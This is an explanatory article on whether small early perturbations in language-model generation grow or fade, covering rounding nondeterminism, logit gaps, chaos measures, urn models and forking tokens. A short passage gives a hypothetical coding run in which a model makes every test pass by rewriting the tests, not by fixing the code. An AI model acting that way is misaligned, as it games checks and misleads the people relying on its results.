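# Do small perturbations early in a language model's generation grow or fade out?

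## What it means for a perturbation to grow, persist or fade

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is usually a word or part of a word. It generates each token from its context, which includes the instructions, the user's request and the text it has written so far. A difference near the start of an answer, even one word, therefore becomes part of the input for every later token. The difference can change what the rest of the answer says, or it can have no visible effect a few sentences later.

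Experiments on this question compare two runs of the same model, one left alone and one changed at a single point. The change, or perturbation, may be a rounding difference, a different token, a passage of inserted text or an altered number inside the network. It grows if the two runs move further apart as generation continues, persists if the distance between them settles at a lasting value, and fades if the perturbed run ends up no different from an unperturbed one. A study's result often depends on how it measures distance and on how far apart two unperturbed runs already are.

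### How a model produces the next token

Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, writes the process as a few short equations. The model first turns every token in the context into a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. A stack of layers, between six and about a hundred of them, then revises these vectors. If x(ℓ) stands for the vectors after layer ℓ, the next layer computes

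x(ℓ+1) = x(ℓ) + f(x(ℓ)),

so it keeps what was there and adds a correction. The numbers at these intermediate stages are the model's activations, or hidden states.

Part of each correction processes every token separately, and the other part, attention, moves information between tokens. For each token, the layer computes three more vectors, called the query, key and value. It compares the newest token's query with the keys of all tokens up to that point, converts the matches into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. A mask hides later tokens, so information travels only forwards. Because the keys and values of old tokens don't change when new ones arrive, the software stores them as cached states instead of recomputing them.

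From the last layer's vector for the newest token, the model computes one score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T),

where T is the temperature. Take three candidates with logits 5, 4 and 2. At T = 1 their probabilities are roughly 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%. Lowering T to 0.5 gives the leader 88%, and raising it to 2 leaves the leader only 55%. As T approaches zero, the most probable token wins every time, which is greedy decoding. The program then adds the chosen token to the context and runs the whole stack again.

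The logit gap is the difference between the two highest logits, here 1. Under greedy decoding, it works as a threshold, because a perturbation that narrows the gap without closing it changes the network's internal activations but not the token chosen at that step. Sampling has no such threshold, since any shift in the logits changes the probabilities, though often by so little that the same random draw still picks the same token.

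### Two routes from an early change to later text

Suppose something alters the model's computation at token 10. The change can reach token 500 through the cached states or through the written text. The keys and values stored at token 10 now differ, and token 500 attends to them or to later states that attended to them. If the change alters token 11, every later step takes the new token as input, just as it would take a word typed by the user.

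A rounding difference or an altered activation changes only the cached states at first. The text stays the same until the perturbation closes the gap between the top two logits at some position and changes which token comes next. Replacing a token or inserting a sentence changes both the text and the cached states from the start.

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, isolated the cached-state route in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model under greedy decoding. They added tiny random changes to the prompt's vectors without changing its words, and restricted attention to the most recent w tokens. With w = 1, each token could attend only to itself, and the perturbation did not spread. With very small windows, the runs diverged almost at once. With intermediate windows, they never diverged, because new tokens pushed the perturbed prompt out of the window before it had changed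 any token choice. The new tokens' states presumably still held traces of the change, but too faint to alter the text. Larger windows kept the prompt within reach, and the runs diverged after a delay.

A deliberate edit to the cache can spread by the same route. *KV cache steering* shapes a model's behaviour by changing the stored keys and values once, just after the model has read the prompt. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) describes an ordinary change to an activation as spreading vertically, through the remaining layers, and horizontally, to later tokens. The cache edit spreads only horizontally, as later tokens attend to the altered keys and values.

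Once the first word differs, however, the text also carries the effect. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) found that a brief intervention could still affect the format of a final answer after a stretch of reasoning, but did not establish whether a lasting internal state or the generated tokens carried the effect. In principle, one could distinguish the two by discarding the cache and having the unmodified model read the same text from the beginning. Its cached states would then depend only on the text, apart from rounding, so any remaining effect must come from the text.

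### Four levels at which two runs can differ

The strictest way to compare two outputs is token by token. A looser way is to compare their meaning, which researchers usually approximate by turning sentences into vectors with a separate model and measuring the distance between them. Researchers can also compare the model's behaviour, such as whether it refuses, which language it answers in, what tone it takes, or whether it deceives. Finally, they can compare the result of the task, such as the final number or whether a program passes its tests.

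A large difference between two runs at one of these levels can be small or absent at another. Suppose a model is asked what 14 pens cost at 3 euros each. One run may write, "Ten pens cost 30 euros and four more cost 12, which makes 42." Another may write, "Multiply 14 by 3. The total is 42 euros." Almost no tokens match by position, but the answer is the same. Now suppose a coat costs 50 euros and its price falls by 20%. A run that restates the problem correctly gets 40 euros. If it writes that the price falls "to" 20% instead of "by" 20%, it gets 10 euros without making any further mistake.

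Runs with the same result can also differ in behaviour. Two coding runs may both end with every test passing, one because the model repaired the faulty function and the other because it rewrote the tests. A study that scores only the final result would count these runs as identical, although the difference matters to someone worried about the model's conduct.

A model's internal state can also be unstable while its text looks stable. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) ran a small model in an artificial loop that feeds back a continuous blend of possible tokens instead of one chosen token. In one case, the most probable token followed the same seven-token cycle for all 2,000 steps, but the internal state was chaotic. It never settled into a cycle, and small differences in it grew by nearly 10% per step.

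### Exponents, attractors and basins

The word "chaos" has a precise meaning here, and it rests on the Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which two nearby trajectories of a system separate. If their initial distance is δ(0), then after t steps

δ(t) ≈ δ(0) · exp(λt),

and λ is the exponent. With λ = 0.1 per token, a difference of one millionth reaches size one after about 138 tokens. With λ = −0.1 a difference of size one shrinks to a millionth over the same stretch. A positive exponent is the reason why weather forecasts have a finite horizon however good the initial measurements are.

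The formula describes only the early phase, while the difference is still small, because two states of a bounded system cannot move apart forever. It hardly applies to written text, because two tokens are either the same or different, and the difference cannot be arbitrarily small. Jaca and colleagues therefore supplement the exponent with the first-divergence time, the number of tokens generated before two runs first produce different tokens.

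An attractor is a state or cycle that a system reaches from many starting points and returns to after small pushes. Those starting points make up its basin. A familiar example in language models is the repetition loop, in which the model writes the same phrase again and again. The effect of a push fades if the system stays inside the basin, but a slightly stronger push can have a lasting effect if it moves the system out. Some states, called metastable, hold a system for a very long time without being attractors, and in a short experiment they look like attractors.

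A perturbation can grow at one level while an attractor confines the system at another. Two simulations of the atmosphere can stop resembling each other day by day while both still produce plausible weather for the region. Likewise, two answers can diverge completely in wording while both remain polite explanations of the same subject. In chaotic systems, nearby trajectories separate rapidly but stay within a limited region, so a divergence in wording is not evidence that behaviour has diverged too.

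Farid points out a weakness in the analogy with physical systems. The full state of a generation is its whole context, which gets longer with every token and so never returns to an earlier state. A loop or an attractor can therefore exist only in a reduced description of that state, such as the most recent tokens. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, uses a different reduced description. He converts outputs into vectors, groups similar ones into clusters and treats each cluster as an end-state. The number and size of the clusters are partly the researcher's choice. A stable end-state also need not be correct, since a model can keep repeating a false claim.

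### Why two unperturbed runs come first

At any temperature above zero, two runs of the same prompt can differ even without an intervention. The rate at which they differ is called the stochastic floor. Kaplanski measured it by running the same prompt twice and changing only the random sampling. In his main setting, where a model repeatedly extends its own transcript, these pairs finished in different clusters about 35% of the time. If perturbed and unperturbed runs disagree in 50% of cases, the perturbation therefore accounts for at most the 15 percentage points above the floor. Kaplanski also distinguishes runs that an injected text moved immediately from runs that were still displaced at the end.

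Subtracting the floor is only a rough correction. If unperturbed runs end in state A with probability 77.5% and otherwise in state B, two independent runs disagree 35% of the time. A perturbation that sends every run to B makes perturbed and unperturbed runs disagree 77.5% of the time, which is only 43 points above that floor even though the perturbation fully determines the outcome. A perturbation that sends every run to A lowers the disagreement to 22.5%, which is below the floor and could be mistaken for no effect. Comparing the probabilities of the outcomes with and without the perturbation avoids both mistakes.

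Experiments with greedy decoding still need a control, because repeated runs can differ even without a perturbation. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) repeated a fixed set of tool-use tasks at temperature zero on three commercially served models. Results from repeated runs correlated at 0.997, 0.966 and 0.961. Rewording the prompts without changing the request produced larger differences than rerunning the original prompts.

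When the perturbation is a change of wording, the experiment needs a separate control for this second source of variation. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model changed its answer in 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing a sentence changed 14.1% of the answers, a statistically indistinguishable rate, so the first result does not by itself show a particular sensitivity to gender. With the same kind of baseline, Yang and colleagues still found a clear gender bias when models guessed occupations from short biographies. They also point out that counting changed answers misses smaller shifts in the distribution, such as a drop in the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85, which leaves the answer unchanged.

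Without such controls, large differences between outputs are hard to interpret. In an example from *LLMbench* (2026), a tool for comparing model outputs, adding a full stop to a prompt left only 33% overlap with the original output. Adding the phrase "step by step", a larger edit, left 41%. The full stop may have caused the difference, or two runs of the unchanged prompt may overlap just as little.

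### A chain that forgets and an urn that does not

Two toy models show how an early difference can either vanish or last. Take first a text that is at every step either in a normal state or in a deviant one, say off the topic. From the normal state it becomes deviant with probability 0.01 per step, and from the deviant state it returns with probability 0.2. If d(t) is the probability of being deviant at step t, then

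d(t+1) = 0.8 · d(t) + 0.01 · (1 − d(t)) = 0.01 + 0.79 · d(t).

If one run starts deviant and another starts normal, their probabilities of being deviant initially differ by 1, and this difference is multiplied by 0.79 at each step. After ten steps, about 9% of it remains. The run that started deviant is still, or again, deviant with probability 13.8%, and the other is deviant with probability 4.3%. After twenty steps, less than 1% of the difference remains. Both probabilities approach 0.01/0.21, or 4.8%, in the long run, so new deviations keep occurring even though the effect of the initial one fades out.

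This is a Markov chain, a random process in which the next step depends only on the current state. Pal and Mesikepp (2025), in *Finite Markov Chains and Monte-Carlo Methods*, call this property forgetfulness, but it does not by itself guarantee that the influence of the starting point disappears. In their example, a walker moves around a ring of six numbered points, one place left or right at each step. A walker who starts on an odd point is always on an odd point after an even number of steps. The starting point's influence decays exponentially if every state can eventually lead to every other and the chain has no such periodic pattern.

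The difference between two runs can also shrink without the deviant run recovering. If the probability of return is zero, the run that started deviant stays deviant, but the difference still shrinks by 1% per step because the normal run has a 1% chance of becoming deviant at each step. After 100 steps, the probability that it has done so is 63%. A study that tracked only the distance between the runs would report that the perturbation was fading.

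Language-model generation is a Markov chain only if the state is the entire context. That state never recurs, so the convergence theorem for finite chains does not guarantee that a perturbation will fade. Pólya's urn is closer to generation in this respect, because every draw permanently changes its contents. The urn begins with one red and one black ball. At each step someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) connects this family of urns with generators of symbol sequences in which the frequency of earlier symbols determines the probability of the next.

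According to Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, the share of red balls always settles down, but at a random value. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, with an average of 1/2. If the first draw is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, and the expected long-run share rises to 2/3. The share does not tend to drift back towards 1/2 because it is a martingale, as *Variations on Reinforced Random Walks* (2023) notes, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value. With r red balls among n, the next draw is red with probability r/n and raises the share to (r+1)/(n+1). Otherwise, the share falls to r/(n+1). The average of these two values, weighted by their probabilities, is r/n.

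If the urn holds 100 balls of each colour, the same red draw raises the expected share of red only from 1/2 to 101/201. That is a quarter of a percentage point, compared with almost 17 points in the previous example. Both shifts are permanent, but the first was larger because the added ball joined a nearly empty urn. A context that contains only one sentence is similar to a nearly empty urn.

If we know only that the fiftieth draw from the small urn was red, we should also expect a long-run red share of 2/3, because the probability of a sequence of colours in this urn does not depend on their order. The red draw is a sign that the urn had probably already filled with red. Forcing the fiftieth draw to be red, however, raises the expected share only to about 51%. Studies that only correlate a token with the final answer measure the equivalent of observing a red draw, while perturbation experiments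 measure the equivalent of forcing one.

In theory, a small change to the urn's rule removes this permanence. Pemantle also describes Friedman's urn, where each draw adds α balls of the drawn colour and a smaller number β of the other. The share of red then always tends to 1/2, even if α is 1,000 and β is 1, but it can take a very long time. The expected imbalance falls in proportion to the number of draws raised to the power −2β/(α+β). If α is 3 and β is 1, halving the imbalance takes four times as many draws. If α is 1,000 and β is 1, it takes more than 10^150 times as many. Over the length of any text a model could write, the effect of an early draw from that last urn would look permanent, and no experiment of realistic length could distinguish it from an urn with truly permanent effects by waiting for the effect to fade.

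## How a tiny numerical difference becomes a different text

Horace He sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a model with 235 billion parameters for *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a report from the AI company Thinking Machines. Every run used greedy decoding and produced 1,000 tokens. The runs produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the runs agreed on the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At token 103, 992 runs continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City", and the other splits came later.

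Every run used the same prompt, weights and decoding rule. The runs differed only in how numbers inside the network were rounded, typically many places after the decimal point.

### Where the first difference comes from

Computers store an activation with a limited number of digits. BF16, a 16-bit format commonly used for language models, keeps 7 binary digits after the leading one. FP16, also 16-bit, keeps 10, and the 32-bit FP32 keeps 23. Just above 1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart, and the hardware rounds any value between two neighbours to one of them.

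Because of this rounding, a sum depends on the order of addition. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half a BF16 step, so adding 1 gives 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 and 1 first gives 1, because 0.0016 is less than half a step, and adding 0.0027 then leaves the sum at 1 for the same reason. In FP32 both orders give the same result.

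A language model computes sums of thousands of terms at every layer. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and Thinking Machines traced the Feynman result to the size of that batch. The software splits up its long sums differently for large and small batches, so one user's result depends on how many others are using the server. Repeating a calculation with an identical batch gives identical results, which counts against the usual explanation that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. After He rewrote the routines so that the order of addition no longer depended on batch size, all 1,000 texts were the same. The new routines were slower, and in a separate test they took 42 seconds on a workload that normally took 26.

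### When a token flips

Greedy decoding hides most rounding differences, because only the order of the two highest logits matters. Suppose token a leads token b in one run, with logits z(a) and z(b), and rounding in a second run changes these logits by e(a) and e(b). Token b overtakes a if

e(b) − e(a) > z(a) − z(b).

The right-hand side is the logit gap. The left-hand side is the difference between the two errors, so an error that raises both logits equally has no effect, however large it is.

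In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested this condition by running the same models on the same hardware in BF16 and in FP16. Depending on the model and the benchmark, between 49% and 100% of the prompts produced different texts. They looked most closely at a model with 1.1 billion parameters, whose texts diverged on 59 of 100 school-level maths problems. At the token where the texts first differed, the median logit gap between the two leading tokens was about 0.00001, and in 30 of the 59 cases the two were exactly tied in BF16. At comparable positions in the texts that agreed, the median gap was 5.9. The typical rounding error in a logit was about 0.026, so changing the leading token at that median gap would have required an error more than 200 times the usual size.

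A token flipped when the text happened to reach a position where two continuations were almost equally good. Rounding errors accumulated over all 22 layers in every run, and their size did not distinguish the runs where a token flipped from those where none did.

Du and colleagues also tried repairing the last step of the computation, the multiplication that turns the final vector into logits. They repeated it in FP32 whenever the logit gap fell below 0.001, which happened at about 1% of tokens. On one type of graphics processor, this raised exact agreement between the two formats by 22 to 36 percentage points. Correcting only the top two candidates worked as well as correcting the whole vocabulary, as one would expect if flips occur between those two tokens. The repair stopped helping at batch sizes of eight or more, where errors from earlier layers dominated, although whether a token flips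 still depends on the logit gap in those cases.

The gap is also an incomplete measure of how hard it is to change a token by disturbing the network's internal state. Each logit is the product of the final state h with a vector w that belongs to the token, so a change δ in the state closes the gap when (w(b) − w(a)) · δ exceeds it. The shortest change that does so has length

gap / ‖w(a) − w(b)‖.

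With a logit gap of 1, two tokens whose vectors lie 2 apart can swap ranks after a push of length 0.5. If the vectors lie only 0.5 apart, the push must have length 2, because most pushes raise or lower both logits together. In *How Stable is the Next Token?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues use this geometry to measure stability as the largest internal disturbance that the leading prediction can withstand. They find that this measure reveals unstable predictions that perplexity, a standard score based only on the output probabilities, misses.

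### How long two runs stay together

If every token had the same small chance p of flipping, the probability that two runs were still identical after n tokens would be (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.001, fewer than 10% of pairs would have diverged after 100 tokens, half after about 693 (ln 0.5 / ln 0.999 = 692.8), and 87% after 2,048.

A lower rate only delays the divergence. With p = 0.0001, about 19% of pairs diverge within 2,048 tokens and 96% within 32,768. Yuan and colleagues set these two lengths as the limits for ordinary models and for reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Even if both kinds of model were equally sensitive at each token, the reasoning models would diverge far more often. They also seem to be more sensitive, because their two most likely next tokens are often nearly tied.

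The constant rate is a simplification. In the Feynman experiment, all runs were identical for 102 tokens, and then 0.8% of them diverged at a single position. The time of first divergence therefore depends on where in a particular text the top candidate tokens are nearly tied, and averaging over many prompts obscures this.

Yuan and colleagues ran four models under greedy decoding in 12 settings, combining two types of graphics processor, two or four processors, and three batch sizes. When a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answered a set of 500 maths problems, its texts diverged across settings on more than 90% of the problems in BF16, often early on, but on only 2.2% in FP32, and usually much later. In one example, two candidate words were nearly tied. "Know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, while "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another. The first pair corresponds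 to a logit gap of ln(49.75/43.91), or 0.125. This is one BF16 step for numbers between 16 and 32, so if the logits were in that range, a single rounding step separated the two words.

The effect on accuracy looks large on one test and small on another. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, the accuracy of the same reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 settings in BF16, and of zero in FP32. But each answer counts for 3.3 points, so the standard deviation in BF16 amounts to fewer than three problems. On the set of 500 problems it was 1.04 points, although almost all the texts diverged. Overall accuracy can hide changes in individual answers, because some turn from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Du and colleagues compared answers one by one and found that switching a 3-billion-parameter model from BF16 to FP16 changed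 whether its answer was correct on 19% of school-level maths problems. On a set of programming tasks, only 26.2% of the same model's texts matched, but its programs passed or failed alike in 97.6% of cases, so whether a flip matters evidently depends on which token it replaces.

Rounding still affects the output under random sampling, even if the experimenter fixes the random draws. Yuan and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each AIME problem in six hardware settings, and the reasoning model's average accuracy varied by 1.7 points in BF16. This is no more than chance would produce, since fresh random draws alone would give a standard deviation of up to 2.3 points with 480 independent answers and an accuracy near 50%. Rounding here seems to replace one sample with another from much the same distribution.

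### A latent phase and then a jump

These experiments compare finished texts. Jaca and colleagues also tracked internal states in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the small reasoning model from their attention-window experiment. The prompts asked for long answers, such as a technical review of propulsion systems for interstellar travel. They again perturbed the prompt's embeddings, the vectors that represent its tokens at the first layer, and used greedy decoding. At each step they measured the angle between the two runs' hidden states, smoothed over 16 tokens.

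In about 90% of the pairs, the two runs at first chose identical tokens, and the perturbation was visible only in the hidden states. During this latent phase, the distance between the states did not grow steadily. It typically shrank, giving a negative fitted exponent. Once one token differed, the distance jumped within a few steps and then levelled off. The remaining 10% or so had irregular profiles.

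The jump explains why an exponential curve fitted these data poorly. When Jaca and colleagues compared the meaning of whole sentences instead of hidden states, the two phases remained but the transition was smoother, as expected from a measure that averages over many tokens.

A perturbation that shrinks can still flip a token later, because what remains of it only has to exceed the gap at one position, and a long text has many. The attention-window experiment fits this account. At the intermediate window sizes where runs never parted, the unperturbed part of the context was large enough to keep the difference below every gap until the perturbed prompt had left the window. In very small windows, the perturbed tokens made up most of the context, so the difference exceeded a gap almost at once. The range of window sizes where runs stay together also depends on the size of the perturbation.

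### What expands a perturbation and what contracts it

Jaca and colleagues also asked which parts of the network enlarge a small difference. For each part, they computed the Jacobian, the matrix that maps a small change in the input to the resulting change in the output. The Jacobian's largest singular value is the factor by which that part stretches a small change in its most sensitive direction.

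In every layer, the feed-forward part, which processes each token separately, enlarged small differences in at least one direction. On average over random directions, it enlarged them in all but the first few layers.

A perturbation changes both the values that an attention layer averages and the attention weights used in that average. Averaging alone cannot enlarge a difference beyond what the layer's fixed weight matrices allow, but a change in the attention weights can, because the layer then takes information from different tokens. Over the whole sequence, attention's largest amplification factor exceeded one at every layer and grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens.

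Normalization works against both. It rescales each token's vector to a standard length, which removes any part of the perturbation that points along the vector. If an earlier step has inflated the vector, normalization shrinks the remaining difference by the same factor. But the direct path that adds each layer's input to its output keeps a copy of the difference. When Jaca and colleagues sent an actual perturbation through all the layers, it grew quickly in the first layers, stayed level through the middle and shrank in the last ones. A second model, with 3.8 billion parameters, behaved the same way.

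These measurements show that the network can amplify a difference, but not that the difference grows from one token to the next. In the artificial loop studied in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, the largest stretch in a single step was typically about thirteenfold, even where the loop settled into a cycle and small differences died out. Each step turns the perturbation in a new direction, which the next step usually stretches much less. The sign of the true exponent shows whether small differences grow or shrink over many steps. Bounds from single steps matched that sign in only 13 of 24 cases, while bounds from blocks of 16 steps matched it in 22.

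### Perturbations near the rounding floor

An experiment on sensitivity needs a perturbation that is small but still larger than the rounding errors. Jaca and colleagues state this condition and set the minimum at about 0.0005, since FP16 numbers between 0.5 and 1 are 0.00049 apart. But their perturbations had a total length of 0.00025 to 0.0005, at or below that minimum, and in the attention-window experiment the length was 0.0001, about a fifth of it. Even if a perturbation of length 0.0004 is spread over only one token's vector, which has 1,536 numbers, it changes each number by only about 0.00001.

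The comparison is not exact, because the floor refers to activations further inside the network, and FP16 represents smaller numbers more finely. The perturbations did have some effect, since the runs diverged, but they probably acted much like a change in rounding. Whether they did matters for the claim that the perturbation stands in for an infinitely small one, but not for the latent phase or the jump.

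*Numerical Instability and Chaos* (Islam, Villarreal and colleagues, 2026) examines perturbations near the limit of numerical precision. The researchers changed the input vectors of two models, with 8 and 20 billion parameters, by tiny amounts and recorded the final hidden state of a single pass, without generating text. They describe three regimes. The smallest changes disappear in rounding, and the output stays identical to the last bit. Somewhat larger ones survive the first rounding and set off a cascade of further rounding differences, whose size hardly depends on the direction of the original change. Still larger ones outweigh the rounding errors, and the output responds as the model's derivatives predict.

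Between the first two regimes, the output stays constant for most small increases in the perturbation and occasionally jumps. Islam and colleagues increased the perturbation in tiny FP32 steps and divided each change in the output by the size of the step. Most steps changed nothing, so the median ratio was exactly zero, but a few produced sudden changes that raised the average to hundreds of thousands or millions. These ratios are so large mostly because the steps are so small. For the larger model, the hidden state never moved by more than 0.0004 in total, and the smallest logit gap along the way equalled the average gap to four decimal places, so no token was close to flipping.

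When two tokens are nearly tied, the same disturbances do decide which one is chosen. For the prompt "The capital of France is", Islam and colleagues first moved the input to a point where the two leading tokens had almost equal logits. They then varied it by at most 0.00000001 in two directions and recorded which token ranked first at each point of a grid. The top token differed in about 16% of pairs of neighbouring points, and the grid split into more than 800 separate patches. The near-tie was artificial, since one token normally has a clear lead after that prompt.

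Higher precision moved the boundaries between the regimes to smaller perturbations but did not remove them. Averaging reduced the erratic behaviour more. A single measurement put the model's sensitivity in its most responsive direction above 900, although its derivatives limit it to 615. When Islam and colleagues averaged over many passes with a little added noise, the estimate settled near 600. Much of the erratic behaviour therefore comes from the arithmetic, and the function it approximates is considerably smoother.

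### Is it chaos?

Jaca and colleagues conclude that language models are chaotic, with some caution about how to interpret the measurements. Islam and colleagues use the word "chaos" for a single pass through the network. Both groups have shown sensitivity, meaning that a tiny change can have a large effect. Chaos also requires that the system be deterministic, that its states stay within a limited region, and that nearby states separate exponentially on average over a long time.

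Greedy decoding meets the determinism requirement if additions are always done in the same order. It also meets the requirement of staying within a limited region, but this is weak evidence because normalization bounds the vectors and the angle between two vectors has a maximum. The distance between any two unrelated texts would level off in the same way.

Exponential separation is hard to establish. An exponent describes only how differences change while they are small, and in ordinary generation the small differences that Jaca and colleagues observed stayed level or shrank. The large increase came with the first different token, which is a jump of finite size. After that the two runs are continuing different texts, so the distance between them no longer shows whether small differences grow or fade. Their plots of when a run returns to an earlier state are also inconclusive. The plots showed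 many short stretches of resemblance, as those of chaotic systems do, but a text that returns to its subject or repeats a sentence pattern could produce them too. The most regular patterns came from lists and repeated templates.

Long-run behavior is also hard to analyze, because the usual theory of long-run averages does not directly apply to a context that keeps growing. If the context is instead limited to the last w tokens, there are finitely many possible contexts, so greedy decoding must eventually return to an earlier one, and the text then repeats forever. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and a window of only ten, there are more than 10^51 possible contexts, so the repetition could take an extremely long time to begin. A definition based only on behavior over infinite time would still classify the system as periodic rather than chaotic.

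*Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* avoids these obstacles by changing the system. The model reads a fixed prompt followed by a single vector, the average of all token embeddings weighted by their probabilities. At each step, a new average replaces the previous one. The context therefore does not grow, and differences can be as small as the arithmetic permits. In this loop, positive exponents appeared in models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and eleven of fourteen models showed chaos at some temperatures without any steering.

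The mathematics of the loop also shows why choosing tokens matters. In the models that use the same vectors for input and output, one step multiplies a small difference by

(1/T) · Σ · J,

where J is the Jacobian of the network and Σ is the covariance of the token embeddings under the model's probabilities. Σ is large when several dissimilar tokens compete, since a slight shift in probability then moves the average a long way. When one token leads by a logit gap Δ and T is low, Σ/T shrinks roughly as exp(−Δ/T)/T. For a gap of 1, lowering T from 0.2 to 0.1 makes this factor about 74 times smaller. As T approaches zero, the loop turns into greedy decoding with a fixed window, and small differences vanish at every step unless two tokens are nearly tied. At very high temperatures the factor 1/T suppresses them instead. In the longest tests without steering, chaos appeared at temperatures between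 about 0.6 and 1.9.

Within this loop, the exponent is useful for predicting whether and when runs separate in 64-bit arithmetic. When only the batch layout changed, 190 of 192 chaotic runs separated, at about the step their exponents implied, and 182 of 192 periodic runs stayed together. In BF16, nearly all runs, including periodic ones, separated within one or two steps because the rounding errors were already large.

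The results partly carry over to Soft Thinking, a method that feeds averaged embeddings back into the model while it reasons. On 256 school-level maths problems, a different batch size changed 21% of its answers, compared with 2.3% for ordinary greedy reasoning in the same 7-billion-parameter model. When both Soft Thinking runs received the same recorded averages at every step, only 6% changed, so most of the effect came from feeding the differences back. However, Soft Thinking solved at most 30% of these problems, while greedy reasoning solved 89%, and wrong answers may be easier to change.

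The paper describes ordinary generation with a growing context as a different system. Farid, who surveys this literature, writes that the divergence of nearby generations has been measured, citing Jaca and colleagues and the continuous-feedback experiments. He also writes that the exponent of generation has not been measured for language models. Both statements can be true because runs can diverge without diverging exponentially.

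Varying the size of the perturbation can distinguish exponential growth from a series of chance near-ties. If a difference grows as exp(λt) until it exceeds a gap, making the initial difference 65,536 times smaller delays the flip by only ln(65,536)/λ tokens, or 111 tokens for λ = 0.1. If the difference does not grow, a flip occurs only when a gap happens to be narrow enough. Such gaps become rarer roughly in proportion to their size, so the typical wait becomes about 65,536 times longer.

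FP32 keeps 16 more binary digits than BF16, so its rounding steps are 65,536 times finer. The measurements by Yuan and colleagues, though made for a different purpose, therefore allow a rough check of whether errors grow. If errors grew with an exponent of 0.1, using FP32 would have delayed divergence by only a few sentences, and most of the long answers would still have diverged, but only 2.2% did. If errors did not grow at all, fewer than one in 10,000 would have diverged. The measured rate lies between these two predictions, perhaps because errors grow slowly, or because FP32 calculations are less precise in practice than the number format suggests.

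A direct test would repeat the same runs with initial perturbations of several sizes and measure how the first-divergence time changes. In 16-bit arithmetic, the range of usable sizes is very narrow. Perturbations below about 0.0005 are lost among the rounding errors, and Jaca and colleagues note that large ones change the first token. The usable range would be many times wider in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic.

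## Which early tokens change the final answer

A different token does not always change the result, as the programming tasks in the rounding experiments showed. To find the tokens that do, researchers stop a text partway, let the model finish it many times, and count how often each final answer occurs.

### Estimating the outcome distribution

The outcome distribution after a token is the probability of each possible final answer, given the text up to and including that token. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) introduced a method for estimating it at every token of an answer. They first had the model write one answer, the base path, by greedy decoding. At each position, they cut the text and tried up to ten next tokens, each with a probability of at least 5%. The model then wrote 30 random continuations for each of these tokens, and a second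 model extracted the final answers.

Suppose the next token is "was" with probability 0.6 and "had" with probability 0.4. Answer A follows in 90% of continuations after "was" but only 20% of those after "had". Before the choice, the probability of A is 0.6 · 0.9 + 0.4 · 0.2 = 0.62. Choosing "was" raises it to 0.9, and choosing "had" lowers it to 0.2. Bigelow and colleagues use the term "forking token" for a token like this, whose replacement sharply changes the outcome distribution.

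The method requires generating about a million tokens for each answer. Finding positions where the next token is uncertain would take much less compute, but at many of these positions the choice of token doesn't affect the result. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a choice between "company" and "company's". A token flips easily when another is almost as likely, but testing whether the flip matters requires generating the continuations.

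### A limit on how many tokens can matter

Let P(t) be the probability of one possible result, such as a correct answer, after t tokens. In the example above, the two possible new values, 0.9 and 0.2, have a probability-weighted average of 0.62, the same as the old value. This average equals the old value for every token the model samples, so P(t) is a martingale, like the share of red balls in Pólya's urn. *Just on Time* (2026) relies on the more general rule that the probability of a fixed event is a martingale as the context grows.

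Let D(t) = P(t) − P(t−1) be the shift that comes with token t. All the shifts together add up to P(T) − p, where p is the probability at the start and P(T) is 1 if the finished text has the result and 0 if it does not. Squaring this sum gives the squares of the individual shifts plus products of shifts at different tokens. The products average zero, because the expected shift at a later token is zero whatever happened earlier. Therefore

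E[D(1)² + … + D(T)²] = E[(P(T) − p)²] = p(1 − p) ≤ 1/4.

A token that shifts the probability by 0.3 or more contributes at least 0.09 to this sum, so a text can contain at most 0.25/0.09, or about 2.8, such tokens on average, whether it has 100 tokens or 100,000. For shifts of 0.1 or more, the limit is 25 tokens. If the model solves the problem 90% of the time, the sum is only 0.09, and the limit for shifts of 0.3 or more falls to one token.

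The bound doesn't determine when the shifts occur or whether a result depends on a few tokens or many. For example, 2,500 shifts of 0.01 also have squares that sum to 0.25. Applied to the rest of the text, the same argument gives P(t)(1 − P(t)) as the expected sum of the squared shifts still to come, which measures how much is still undecided. This is 0.25 when P(t) is 0.5 and 0.0475, about a fifth as much, when P(t) is 0.95.

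The bound covers only the tokens that the model actually writes. Many more positions can have an unlikely alternative that would have changed the result. If the alternative has a probability of 5% and would shift the result by 0.3, the position may add as little as about 0.05 · 0.3² = 0.0045 to the expected sum, so around 50 such positions would fit within the bound.

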